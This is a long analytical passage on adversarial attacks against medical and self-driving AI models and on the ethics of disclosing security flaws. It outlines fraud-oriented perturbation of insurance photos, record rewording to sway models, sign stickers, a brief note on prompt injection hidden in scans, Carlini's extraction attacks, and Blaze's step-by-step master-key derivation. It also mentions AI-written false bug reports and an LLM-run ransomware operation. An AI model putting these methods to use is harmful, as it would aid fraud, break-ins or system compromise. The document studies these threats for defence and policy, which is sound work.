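Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to tell real images from altered ones in a mixed set. Next they studied 100 pairs, each showing a real image beside its altered version, and took the test again with new images. The table shows the share of each kind they identified correctly.

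| Reader's experience | Altered, before training | Altered, after | Real, before training | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training helped two readers recognise altered images but made the least experienced reader worse at it. One of the two who improved also began to reject about half of the real images, so part of that reader's gain came from being more suspicious of all images.

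Even the best reader's results would be hard to use in a hospital, because half of the test images were altered, whereas real attacks would presumably be very rare. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, a reader who recognises 70% of altered images and 95% of real ones would raise about 500 false alarms per 10,000 images and would miss the one altered image 30% of the time. However, radiologists in a hospital can compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and with other test results, which the experiment did not allow.

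### When the reviewer relies on the machine

Neither experiment tested how a wrong answer from a model affects a clinician's diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues had the radiologists and the screening model read the scans separately, and the specialists in the mammogram study made no diagnosis. Both experiments therefore leave out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. A radiologist who would have noticed a small tumour unaided might look less carefully after the software reports a normal scan.

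*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* has a more suitable design for measuring this. Ten radiologists each read 720 mammography exams, blurred to different degrees, and decided whether each breast had cancer. If researchers replaced the blurring with an attack and showed some of the radiologists the model's answer, they could measure how many correct diagnoses that answer reversed.

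The value of a review also depends on what clinicians can check. They can compare a visible tumour with the software's report, but a risk score may combine many faint features that no one can assess by eye. If software moves urgent cases to the front of the queue, an attack that hides a collapsed lung from it could delay the review itself. The scan might wait for hours among routine ones before reaching a radiologist, who could then recognise the condition immediately.

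## Who would attack, and what is known of real attacks

Someone able to attack a medical model or a self-driving car would also need a reason to do it, and a reason to use an adversarial example instead of a simpler trick. In health care, the most obvious motive for an attack is money.

### Billing fraud and drug trials

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues make this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* that builds on the 2018 experiments with medical image classifiers. Insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Doctors and hospitals try to maximise these payments, and insurers try to minimise them. Insurers typically screen claims with automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning, so anyone who inflates a bill already has to get past an algorithm.

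The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. That figure comes from a 2014 *BMJ* article and covers fraud of every kind, so it indicates how much money is at stake but not how much someone could gain by attacking a model.

Some providers bill for treatment that never took place, but misrepresentation is often subtler. In upcoding, a provider bills for a more expensive service related to the one it performed. Other practices are harder to condemn because the codes are accurate, even though doctors choose them to get claims paid. For example, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

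People find such combinations by experience. Finlayson and colleagues expect that software could search automatically for the codes that bring the highest payment or the lowest risk of rejection. Changes in wording could also mislead a model. In their hypothetical example, a doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and a model that predicts opioid abuse lowers its estimate of the patient's risk from high to low.

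In their main example, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier finds melanoma in the photograph. A dishonest clinic might begin by sending photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer could respond with human audits, or with software that checks whether the photograph shows the right patient. The clinic could then photograph the right mole and add an imperceptible perturbation to the image. A carefully chosen camera angle can also change a model's answer, and this would be very hard to prove as fraud because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

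Each step takes more effort than the last, so the clinic has no reason to take it until the insurer blocks the easier one. By this reasoning, clinics would use adversarial perturbations only where an insurer demands images, lets a model judge them and catches swapped photographs. Finlayson and colleagues reported that in 2019 many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof of a claim, but they named no insurer that let a classifier judge the photographs. The strength of the motive now depends on how many insurers have since begun to do so.

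Drug companies could have a similar motive. The FDA and other regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether treatments work in clinical trials. If an algorithm compared images of each patient from before and after treatment, a company could perturb the later images to make the algorithm report an improvement. One successful attack might decide whether a drug reaches the market, and market approval is worth far more than a payment for removing a mole. This case, too, is hypothetical, because it depends on regulators adopting such measurements.

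### When an attack is a workaround

Some attackers might mean well. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong opioid but expects the insurer's model to refuse the prescription. The doctor could guarantee approval by typing certain billing codes or phrases into the record.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, argues that the *Science* article gives such cases too little weight. Slee defines a workaround as an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, the opposite of an adversarial example. He cites research on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who had to enter clients' details into an automated system that decided what each client would receive. They learned to enter the details in ways that produced the decisions they thought right.

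Researchers in a laboratory can easily tell a fraudulent alteration from a correction, because they know the correct label of every image. But specialists may disagree about whether a photograph shows cancer, and then the same altered photograph could be either. Both sides accept this ambiguity, but Finlayson and colleagues worry that it would protect fraudsters, while Slee worries that measures against fraud would catch honest doctors.

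Their disagreement matters most in choosing a remedy. Finlayson and colleagues suggest computing a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered, so an investigator could detect tampering by comparing codes. Slee objects that hashing would also prevent workarounds and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry clerks. He adds that the proposal treats the provider as the likely attacker, although insurers have incentives of their own. Some critics accuse insurers of routinely refusing services they should cover, knowing that many doctors and patients won't have time to appeal.

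Slee's objection is more convincing for codes and wording than for images. A doctor who rewords a record is still describing the patient, but one who adds calculated noise to a photograph has altered evidence that other clinicians may rely on. A hash of the image would miss most workarounds, including reworded records. It would also miss an unusual camera angle, because the doctor chooses the angle before the camera captures the image.

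### What an attacker would gain from a car

A dishonest clinic earns money each time a false insurance claim succeeds. Attacking a self-driving car earns no money directly, so the attacker needs another motive, such as sabotage, extortion or mischief.

A saboteur might want to injure people or to damage the company that operates the car. A subtle attack suits the second aim because the public may blame the car if it ignores a stop sign with a few stickers on it. If someone had knocked the sign down, investigators would look for that person instead. Eykholt and colleagues designed some of their stickers to look like graffiti, which is so common that few people would suspect an attack. But the saboteur would need stickers that work on that company's cars, and published sign attacks rarely worked when Wang and colleagues tried them on commercial cars.

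To extort a company, an attacker would have to show that the attack works and that they can repeat it. Cars that run the same software may all have the same weakness, which would increase the sum the attacker could demand. But each demonstration would help the company find the altered object and correct its software, and one update could protect the whole fleet.

A prankster wants amusement or attention, and would probably be content with any visible reaction, such as a car braking for a false sign. This is the easiest of the three aims to achieve, because it requires no crash or particular victim. A prankster would probably copy an existing pattern or do something cruder rather than spend weeks calculating one.

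None of these motives offers the steady income that billing fraud does, which supports Finlayson and colleagues' view that adversarial examples could plausibly appear first in health care. Even so, one successful attack on the road could do more harm than one false billing claim.

### Simpler ways to get the same result

Even an attacker with a strong motive may not need an adversarial perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on defences assumes an attacker who starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. The paper compares this assumption with attacks on real products and services, and sorts the attacks by what the attacker has to preserve.

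| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| The input must contain certain content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| The input must not look or sound suspicious | A television advert that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| The content of a particular original must survive | An illegal stream of a boxing match that evades a copyright filter |
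| Nobody can tell the input from the original | No compelling example found |

Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. The pirate streaming the boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result as long as they can follow the match.

Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about stop signs. An attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work at any distance and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even if there are no attackers.

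A subtle attack has some advantages that this comparison leaves out. A sign with stickers might affect only automated cars and stay up for weeks, whereas a fallen sign also endangers human drivers, one of whom may report it within hours. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can give an attacker deniability or more time, but point out that it is rarely essential, because an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one.

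The same reasoning applies to the insurance example. The clinic takes the photograph, and the insurer's auditor never sees the unaltered version. The altered photograph only has to be a believable picture of the right patient's mole, so the clinic can alter it more than laboratory experiments allow. This makes the fraud easier than those experiments suggest, and a model trained to resist only tiny perturbations might still approve the claim.

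### What attackers of working systems do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. A cybersecurity company gave them data from a working deep-learning detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 alone, experts had to check by hand about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence.

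The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades. They found no evidence of adversarial examples built with gradients.

The sample, however, contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. A phishing page that made the detector confidently wrong, as PGD did to the models in the medical experiments, would not have gone to the experts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients.

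Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit, though, and the winners were the last. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack in queries, which leaves out the time people spend on it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

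A real attacker also has to defeat a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, another case in the paper, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on sending many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning model at the end.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent check. It also explains that such attacks would be impractical in that field because outsiders can neither see a detector's gradients nor send it queries.

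These findings concern phishing, spam and network security, where attackers have had years to learn which simple tricks work. They apply less well to a clinic that must make one particular photograph look malignant to a model. They also give little reason to doubt that attackers will use prompt injection, which requires no gradients and is easy to try. If attackers prefer easy methods, then where hospitals use models that read text, they are more likely to hide written instructions in a scan than to calculate a perturbation.

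### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems can reveal attacks that never reached the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said they had.

| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Inputs that made a model err | 3 |
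| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No detail, or too vague to classify | 9 |

Only five practitioners, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning itself, and some of those cases are doubtful. In one of the three input attacks, job applicants flooded a system to improve their chances. In the other two, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

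Health care was the largest sector in the survey, with 18 respondents, yet none of the five descriptions mentions a medical system. Eighteen people are too few to rule out rare attacks. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so 3.6% is not an estimate of how common attacks are across industry.

About half of respondents rated their likelihood of being attacked in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Those who considered input attacks irrelevant most often argued that an attacker could not reach the data. Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive.

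Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, found similar priorities in earlier interviews with 28 organisations, including five in health care. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because the organisations did not make products such as cars or drones. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with the usual threats of malware and targeted fraudulent emails.

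*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. Every threat model applied to some systems in use, so a lack of concern does not show that the threats are unrealistic. However, researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they usually would.

### What incident databases contain

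The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for their 2023 paper, they found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

A later analysis seems to disagree. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies a small group of cases from the same database, labeling at least six as traditional attacks and at least three as adversarial, two of them white-box. The difference could come from newer cases or a broader definition. The labels describe what the attacker knew and aimed at, but not whether the attacker was a criminal or a researcher testing a system.

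Larger collections exist, but most of their entries are not attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 incidents involving language models and classifies 6,639 of them. Of the classified incidents, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which record flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The other 342 come from a collection of news about AI harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and the misuse of deepfakes. These incidents are useful evidence about weaknesses in language-model software, but they cannot show how often people attack image classifiers in hospitals or cars.

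*When Your AI Becomes a Target* combines earlier reports of security incidents with newly collected ones in a database of only 32 incidents. According to the paper, published reports often leave out crucial information about the company and the application, so it is hard to establish what the attackers wanted.

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Later evidence does not contradict them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched across all sectors, and Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues concluded in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) that such attacks had not posed a significant threat to complex systems outside the laboratory. But neither team looked specifically at health care. The 2019 statement is probably still true of publicly known attacks, though this is less certain for the past three years because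 there is less evidence from after 2023.

### Attacks that leave no record

An empty record is only informative if someone would have noticed the attacks. Suppose that n attacks have taken place and that each had a probability d of being discovered and reported, independently of the others. The chance that none appears in the record is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If victims discover half of all attacks, the chance that ten attacks would all go unrecorded is about 0.1%, so the absence of any recorded attacks would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. If victims discover only 1% of attacks, there is a 37% chance that even 100 would all go unrecorded.

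There is good reason to think that d is low for many organisations. Of the 25 organisations that answered Siva Kumar and colleagues on this point, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and most of their security engineers could not detect an attack on these systems. Organisations that detect an attack may not know how to report it. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that existing schemes for reporting security or AI incidents are insufficient for attacks on AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges that public databases also suffer from reporting bias.

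Some types of attack are also more likely to be discovered than others. A successful billing attack leaves an approved claim and a photograph that looks normal, so the insurer has no reason to investigate. A crash brings investigators, who may find a patch or an altered sign but could miss a laser or projector that the attacker has taken away. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that cause crashes than against fraud.

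Large-scale fraud could still leave traces. If a clinic used perturbations to get hundreds of harmless moles approved for removal and sent the tissue to a laboratory, the laboratory would confirm melanoma in suspiciously few cases. An insurer could also search its stored photographs with attack detectors like those Ma and colleagues built. Some attacks might evade the detectors, but a search that found nothing would be better evidence against such fraud than the present lack of reports.

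The possibility of hidden attacks is not evidence that they happen, since the same argument would support any threat that nobody can observe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that real attackers compute gradients, and they call for research on how to identify adversarial examples after an attack.

Meanwhile, hospitals and companies have to decide how much protection to buy without knowing how often attacks occur. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple model of this decision. A robust model, one that resists attacks, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the robust model is worthwhile only when

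z < A · p

Here A is the accuracy of the ordinary model, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model must lose less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation favours robustness because it assumes that every attack defeats the ordinary model and none defeats the robust one, and because it ignores the extra cost of training.

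The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. When an attack costs k times as much, the same comparison gives

z < k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

With k = 100 and one attack in 10,000 inputs, the acceptable loss rises to about 0.94 percentage points, almost as much as in the first example. Raff and colleagues note that k can be large in fraud, because a criminal may move the money out of reach. In diagnosis, k may be much closer to 1, because a missed tumour does the patient the same harm whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it. A hospital that gave up accuracy to resist rare attacks could therefore harm more patients than it protected.

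## How publishing attacks is justified

Researchers have published dozens of ways to deceive medical models and self-driving cars, but almost no criminal attacks of this kind are on public record. A critic could reasonably ask whether publishing these methods gives criminals ideas. Researchers usually answer with arguments from computer security, where people have debated for decades whether to publish the flaws they find.

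### Safety that doesn't depend on a secret design

Cryptographers follow the principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system's safety should depend on a secret numeric key, not on a secret algorithm. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons. Users can have different keys and replace them easily, so one leaked key does limited damage, whereas an algorithm is hard to change. Designers can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but they can't predict how hard it would be to guess the algorithm.

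If a system follows this principle, publishing its design does little harm. A system that fails once outsiders understand it was never very safe, and its owner is better off knowing that.

Kerckhoffs' principle applies to systems whose security depends only on a secret key, but some things have no key. Princeton CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean, which has to rely on a secret route because nobody can encrypt a ship. An image classifier is more like the ship than a cipher. Its developer can keep the parameters secret, but a transfer attack may work without them. Retraining the model after a leak isn't like changing a key either, because an attack on the old version may transfer to the new one. The principle is therefore a good reason for developers not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing an attack on a medical model is harmless, because these models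 don't stay safe once everyone knows how they work.

### What criminals already know

Another argument for publishing attacks dates from 1853, when the lock maker A. C. Hobbs replied to people who thought that discussing the weaknesses of locks would encourage theft. The computer scientist Matt Blaze reprints the reply in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* "Rogues are very keen in their profession," Hobbs wrote, and they already knew more about lock-picking than any book could teach them. He compared the worry to an earlier alarm over reports of how London's milk was adulterated. Dishonest milkmen already knew the methods, so only their customers learned anything from the reports.

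Locksmiths later changed their minds. A standard textbook on opening safes, published privately in 1953, advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered the skill.

Hobbs' argument treats criminals as one group with the same knowledge. A professional burglar may know how to defeat a lock when an angry former employee does not, and publishing the method helps the employee. The argument's strength also depends on who found the weakness first. Spammers were disguising words to get past filters before researchers took up the subject, so papers on those tricks taught them little. But researchers developed the gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and the studies that looked for criminals using gradients found none. We therefore can't assume that criminals already knew about these attacks.

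### Publicity as pressure on the maker

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw as soon as someone finds it. Its supporters argue that this lets users protect themselves and forces the maker to act. Securosis (2006), a security industry blog, supported it reluctantly, conceding that it helps criminals but arguing that many software companies would neglect security without the threat of disclosure.

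The drawback of publishing an attack is that attackers read the announcement too. According to an article from the London School of Economics, a correction can take a long time to reach every affected system, and attackers won't wait for it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher.

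Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, is meant to keep pressure on the maker to fix a flaw while reducing the risk of publishing it. The researcher tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains that software companies and emergency response teams prefer this approach, while many practitioners defended full disclosure as essential for making defenders aware of a problem. Without the promise to publish, the maker could postpone the fix indefinitely.

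This arrangement suits software because a company can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The arrangement works less well when nobody can fix the flaw or the fix is too expensive.

### The master-key attack

Blaze faced that problem when he applied the methods of code-breaking to door locks. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), he showed how anyone with one lock and its ordinary key could make a master key for the whole building.

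The lock contains a row of pin stacks, each with a break in it. The cuts in the right key lift the stacks until all the breaks line up and the lock can turn. In a building with a master key, most stacks have a second break at the height the master key needs. The stacks work independently, so a key that matches the ordinary key in some positions and the master key in others also opens the lock.

Suppose that a lock has five stacks and four possible heights, and that the attacker's own key is 11111. The attacker cuts test keys that differ only in the first position: 21111, 31111 and 41111. If 41111 opens the lock, the master key has a 4 in that position. The attacker then does the same for the other four positions. With P stacks and H heights, the numbers are

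possible keys = H^P

tests needed = P · (H − 1)

A lock with six stacks and seven heights has 117,649 possible keys, but the attacker needs at most 36 tests. They can start with a shallow cut and file the same blank deeper after each failure, so each position needs only one blank. Blaze put the cost of materials at less than two dollars. He tried the method on working systems in schools and businesses, with locks from four manufacturers, and found the master key every time, usually in a few minutes.

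There was no good way to repair the locks already in use. If the owner of a building changed the master key, anyone with an ordinary key could work out the new one the same way. A locksmith could add false breaks to confuse an attacker. One in each of six stacks would leave 2⁶ = 64 candidates for the master key, but would also reduce the number of different keys available and make the locks somewhat easier to pick. Some locks with a separate mechanism for the master key resisted the attack completely, but switching to them meant replacing the old ones. Blaze (2003) wrote in the fact sheet *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure other than giving up the master key.

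Blaze first circulated details of the method quietly among locksmiths, police and security researchers. He published a warning in January 2003, after seeing evidence that the method was spreading among criminals. He argued that nobody could keep it secret by then, so a warning would do more good than harm.

After *The New York Times* reported Blaze's method of attacking master-keyed locks, angry locksmiths wrote to him. According to *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003), most of them complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints cancelled each other out, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew the method. A disgruntled office worker with a key probably didn't, and might have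 learned of it from the newspaper.

Blaze's better argument concerns the customers. According to Schneier's *Locks and Full Disclosure*, locksmiths and criminals had known about the technique for over a century, but buyers had not. The more resistant designs sold badly because buyers had no reason to pay for them. Publication therefore helped future buyers most. It immediately exposed owners of existing systems, who needed time and money to respond. Blaze wrote within days of the newspaper story, too early to know whether it led to any break-ins.

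### When disclosure helps

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why computer experts distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but anyone who survives or sees the fall will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. A hidden defence therefore works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly. Software usually faces repeated attacks, because millions of people have the same program and attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

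Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a later version of the work, which compares how much a disclosure helps each side. Swire names each combination.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Programmers who publish their code assume they are in the top left cell, because they expect attackers to learn little they couldn't find out anyway and outsiders to suggest improvements that other users will adopt. An army that published the position of its mines would be in the bottom right cell. It can tell its own soldiers privately and order them to change the defences, so it gains nothing from informing everyone else. Disclosure is more useful when many separate people need the warning, they can't be reached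 without also reaching attackers, and nobody can order them to act on it.

The weakest assumption is that attackers learn little from disclosure. Swire compares it to the strongest version of a finance theory, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, even private information. Shostack, a security specialist, thinks the comparison goes too far. He argues that information about flaws also passes through restricted and underground markets, and that attackers may have enough of it without having all of it. When Swire announced his paper, he concluded that the sayings "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong.

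Under the model, the case for publishing an attack depends on the AI system. A company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis can change the software in all of them, so a private warning about a sign that its cars misread would achieve most of what a public one would. Hospitals have many suppliers, and some of their clinicians use general-purpose models on their own, so a private warning to one company would miss most of those suppliers and clinicians. Secrecy is also a poor defence for an insurer whose model assesses photographs from thousands of clinics, since each clinic can keep submitting images and learn from the results.

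### Whether finding flaws pays

The case for disclosure assumes that someone else would eventually find the flaw. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, Rescorla argued, there is no reason to expect any break-ins as a result. Criminals can exploit it only if they find it themselves or someone discloses it. Publishing is then worthwhile, on a simple version of this reasoning, when

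r · S > D

Here r is the probability that criminals would find the flaw on their own, S is the harm they would do by exploiting it while defenders were unaware of it, and D is the harm that follows publication, mostly to people who have not installed the fix. If secret use of a flaw would compromise 1,000 computers and publication would lead to attacks on 100, publication reduces expected harm only if r is above 10%.

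Publication is much harder to justify when the flaw cannot be repaired. D may then be nearly as large as S, in which case publishing is justified only if criminals are almost certain to find the flaw. Blaze's reason for going public fits this condition, because he believed that criminals already knew about the flaw.

Rescorla also looked for signs that finding flaws was making software better. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should find fewer as a program aged. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stayed constant over long periods. Rescorla concluded in *Paper announcement* that, without an improvement in quality, there was no reason to believe that disclosing flaws reduced the total cost of break-ins. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because the same data may also fit a falling rate.

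Rescorla's critics concentrated on the chance that someone else would rediscover a bug. Cramer (2004), of Duke University, objected that the analysis assumed this chance was very low. Another critic wrote that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question and had not been studied enough.

Criminals are more likely to find a particular flaw in a program if it has few flaws. Suppose that they find ten flaws a year in a program and that all its flaws are equally easy to find. Their chance of finding a particular flaw that year is 1% if the program has 1,000 flaws and 20% if it has 50. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, and people who use the same tools and look in the same places will find the same flaws more often than in this example.

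Andy Ozment found evidence in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. He and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis in 2006 with more data. The supply still shrank, but the decline began later in the system's life and was slower than Ozment had predicted. This supports the view that finding flaws can improve a program, though an ordinary program might improve less, because OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security.

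The supply argument doesn't carry over well to adversarial examples. Fixing a software bug removes one of a finite number, but training a model to handle a published sticker that made it misread a stop sign removes only one of an enormous number of patterns that might work. Another reply to Rescorla suits machine learning better. Ariel Waissbein, of the company Core Security, argued that the real benefit comes when researchers learn from individual flaws, develop a theory of them and find lasting solutions to whole classes of problem. On that view, the case for publishing an attack depends on how much researchers learn from it about the whole class, so the tenth paper about a similar sticker has a weaker case than the first.

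### Bug reports written by AI

A period of private disclosure is useful only if the maker can fix the flaw before anyone else finds it. AI tools that search for bugs strained this arrangement in 2026 because makers received more reports and other people could probably find the same flaws sooner.

The first problem was false reports. In early 2026 the developers of curl, a data-transfer program used by billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. Happe and colleagues explain that about 15% of reports had traditionally been valid, but the share fell to 5% in 2025 as people submitted convincing but false reports written by language models. The number of reports had also reached a record. A model can write such a report in seconds, but an expert may need hours to show that it is wrong.

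The reports then became much better, which created more work of a different kind. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, said the maintainers were spending several hours a day on good reports. The international register of software flaws gained more entries in March and April 2026 than in any earlier months since it began in 1999. In April, Mozilla identified 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One Firefox release contained 271 fixes that Mozilla credited to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

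This looks like a success for Firefox, because Mozilla had the staff and tools to repair about 20 times as many flaws as usual. A small volunteer project that received the same increase might still be working through its reports when the agreed period ended. Extending the period would help the project but leave its users exposed for longer.

Rediscovery may also be faster now, because researchers and criminals are more likely to find the same flaws if they ask the same few models to examine the same program. The evidence that criminals do this is still limited. In the abuse reports from AI companies that Happe and colleagues reviewed, criminals used language models mainly to speed up familiar work and rarely for new kinds of attack. But the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came later, in July 2026.

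Publishing an AI agent that searches for flaws raises a further problem. A researcher who has written an attack on one program can warn its maker, but there is no single maker to warn about an agent that can attack almost any program. Happe and colleagues therefore consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for such tools. Methods for attacking image classifiers have raised the same problem for years. PGD, for example, works on models from many developers, most of whom its inventors could not have identified.

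### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini moved from conventional computer security to machine learning, and in *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) he adapts computer security's rules for publishing flaws. He places every flaw on a scale from easy to impossible to repair. The easier the repair, the more reason there is to give the maker time before publishing. If no repair is possible, a delay only lets more people come to rely on something that doesn't protect them.

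His own decisions show how the rule works.

| Flaw | Could someone repair it? | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| A university's enrolment system let him change other students' records | Yes, but its builders had left | Kept quiet for four years |
| Anyone could buy expired web domains that hosted training images and replace the pictures | Yes, for each dataset | Warned the datasets' owners, who added checks, then published |
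| Repeated queries revealed part of a ChatGPT model | Yes | Told OpenAI and published after its fix |
| ChatGPT revealed some of its training data | Yes | Gave OpenAI 90 days |
| Software for protecting artists' images failed to protect them | Not for images already online | Sent its designers a draft and published without waiting for a fix |

Another group independently found the method for copying part of a model and published it a week after Carlini's team, which is a small piece of evidence that attacks can be rediscovered.

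The last case was controversial. The software, Glaze, adds adversarial noise to an artist's pictures so that models trained on them learn badly. Ben Zhao, whose group at the University of Chicago designed Glaze, criticised Carlini publicly, and the essay is Carlini's reply. Carlini argues that artists cannot take back a picture once someone has downloaded it. A company could save the protected pictures and wait for an attack to appear, so delaying disclosure would lead more artists to post work under a false sense of security. This is a good reason to warn artists quickly but a weaker reason to publish a working method, which could also help companies that would not have found one themselves, though Carlini says the attack was quite simple.

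The rule needs a second part, because what users can do with a warning matters as much as what the maker can do. Nobody was likely to repair the enrolment system soon, which by itself might have favoured publication. But students had to use it, so a warning would have helped only attackers, and Carlini stayed silent. Blaze's locks were also hard to repair, but their owners could choose something else or keep keys to important rooms out of the system.

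A developer can't remove a classifier's general sensitivity to small perturbations with one update. But a hospital that knows about the weakness can have a clinician check the results, and a hospital that hasn't yet bought the product can ask for better evidence. Patients usually can't choose which software reads their scans, and pedestrians can't choose which cars pass them, so publication helps them only if a hospital, company or regulator acts on it. A particular sign that fools one company's cars is closer to an ordinary bug, so there is a stronger case for telling the company first. The team that tested published sign attacks on commercial cars did this.

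When Carlini began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, he published without much coordination because he thought almost nobody was using them. This was already not quite true in medicine, where the FDA authorised an autonomous diagnostic system that year. He now takes more care because the models are used everywhere. Happe and colleagues report that people who build hacking agents often make a similar argument, that their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use. But a published paper remains available after the technology improves and this argument no longer holds.

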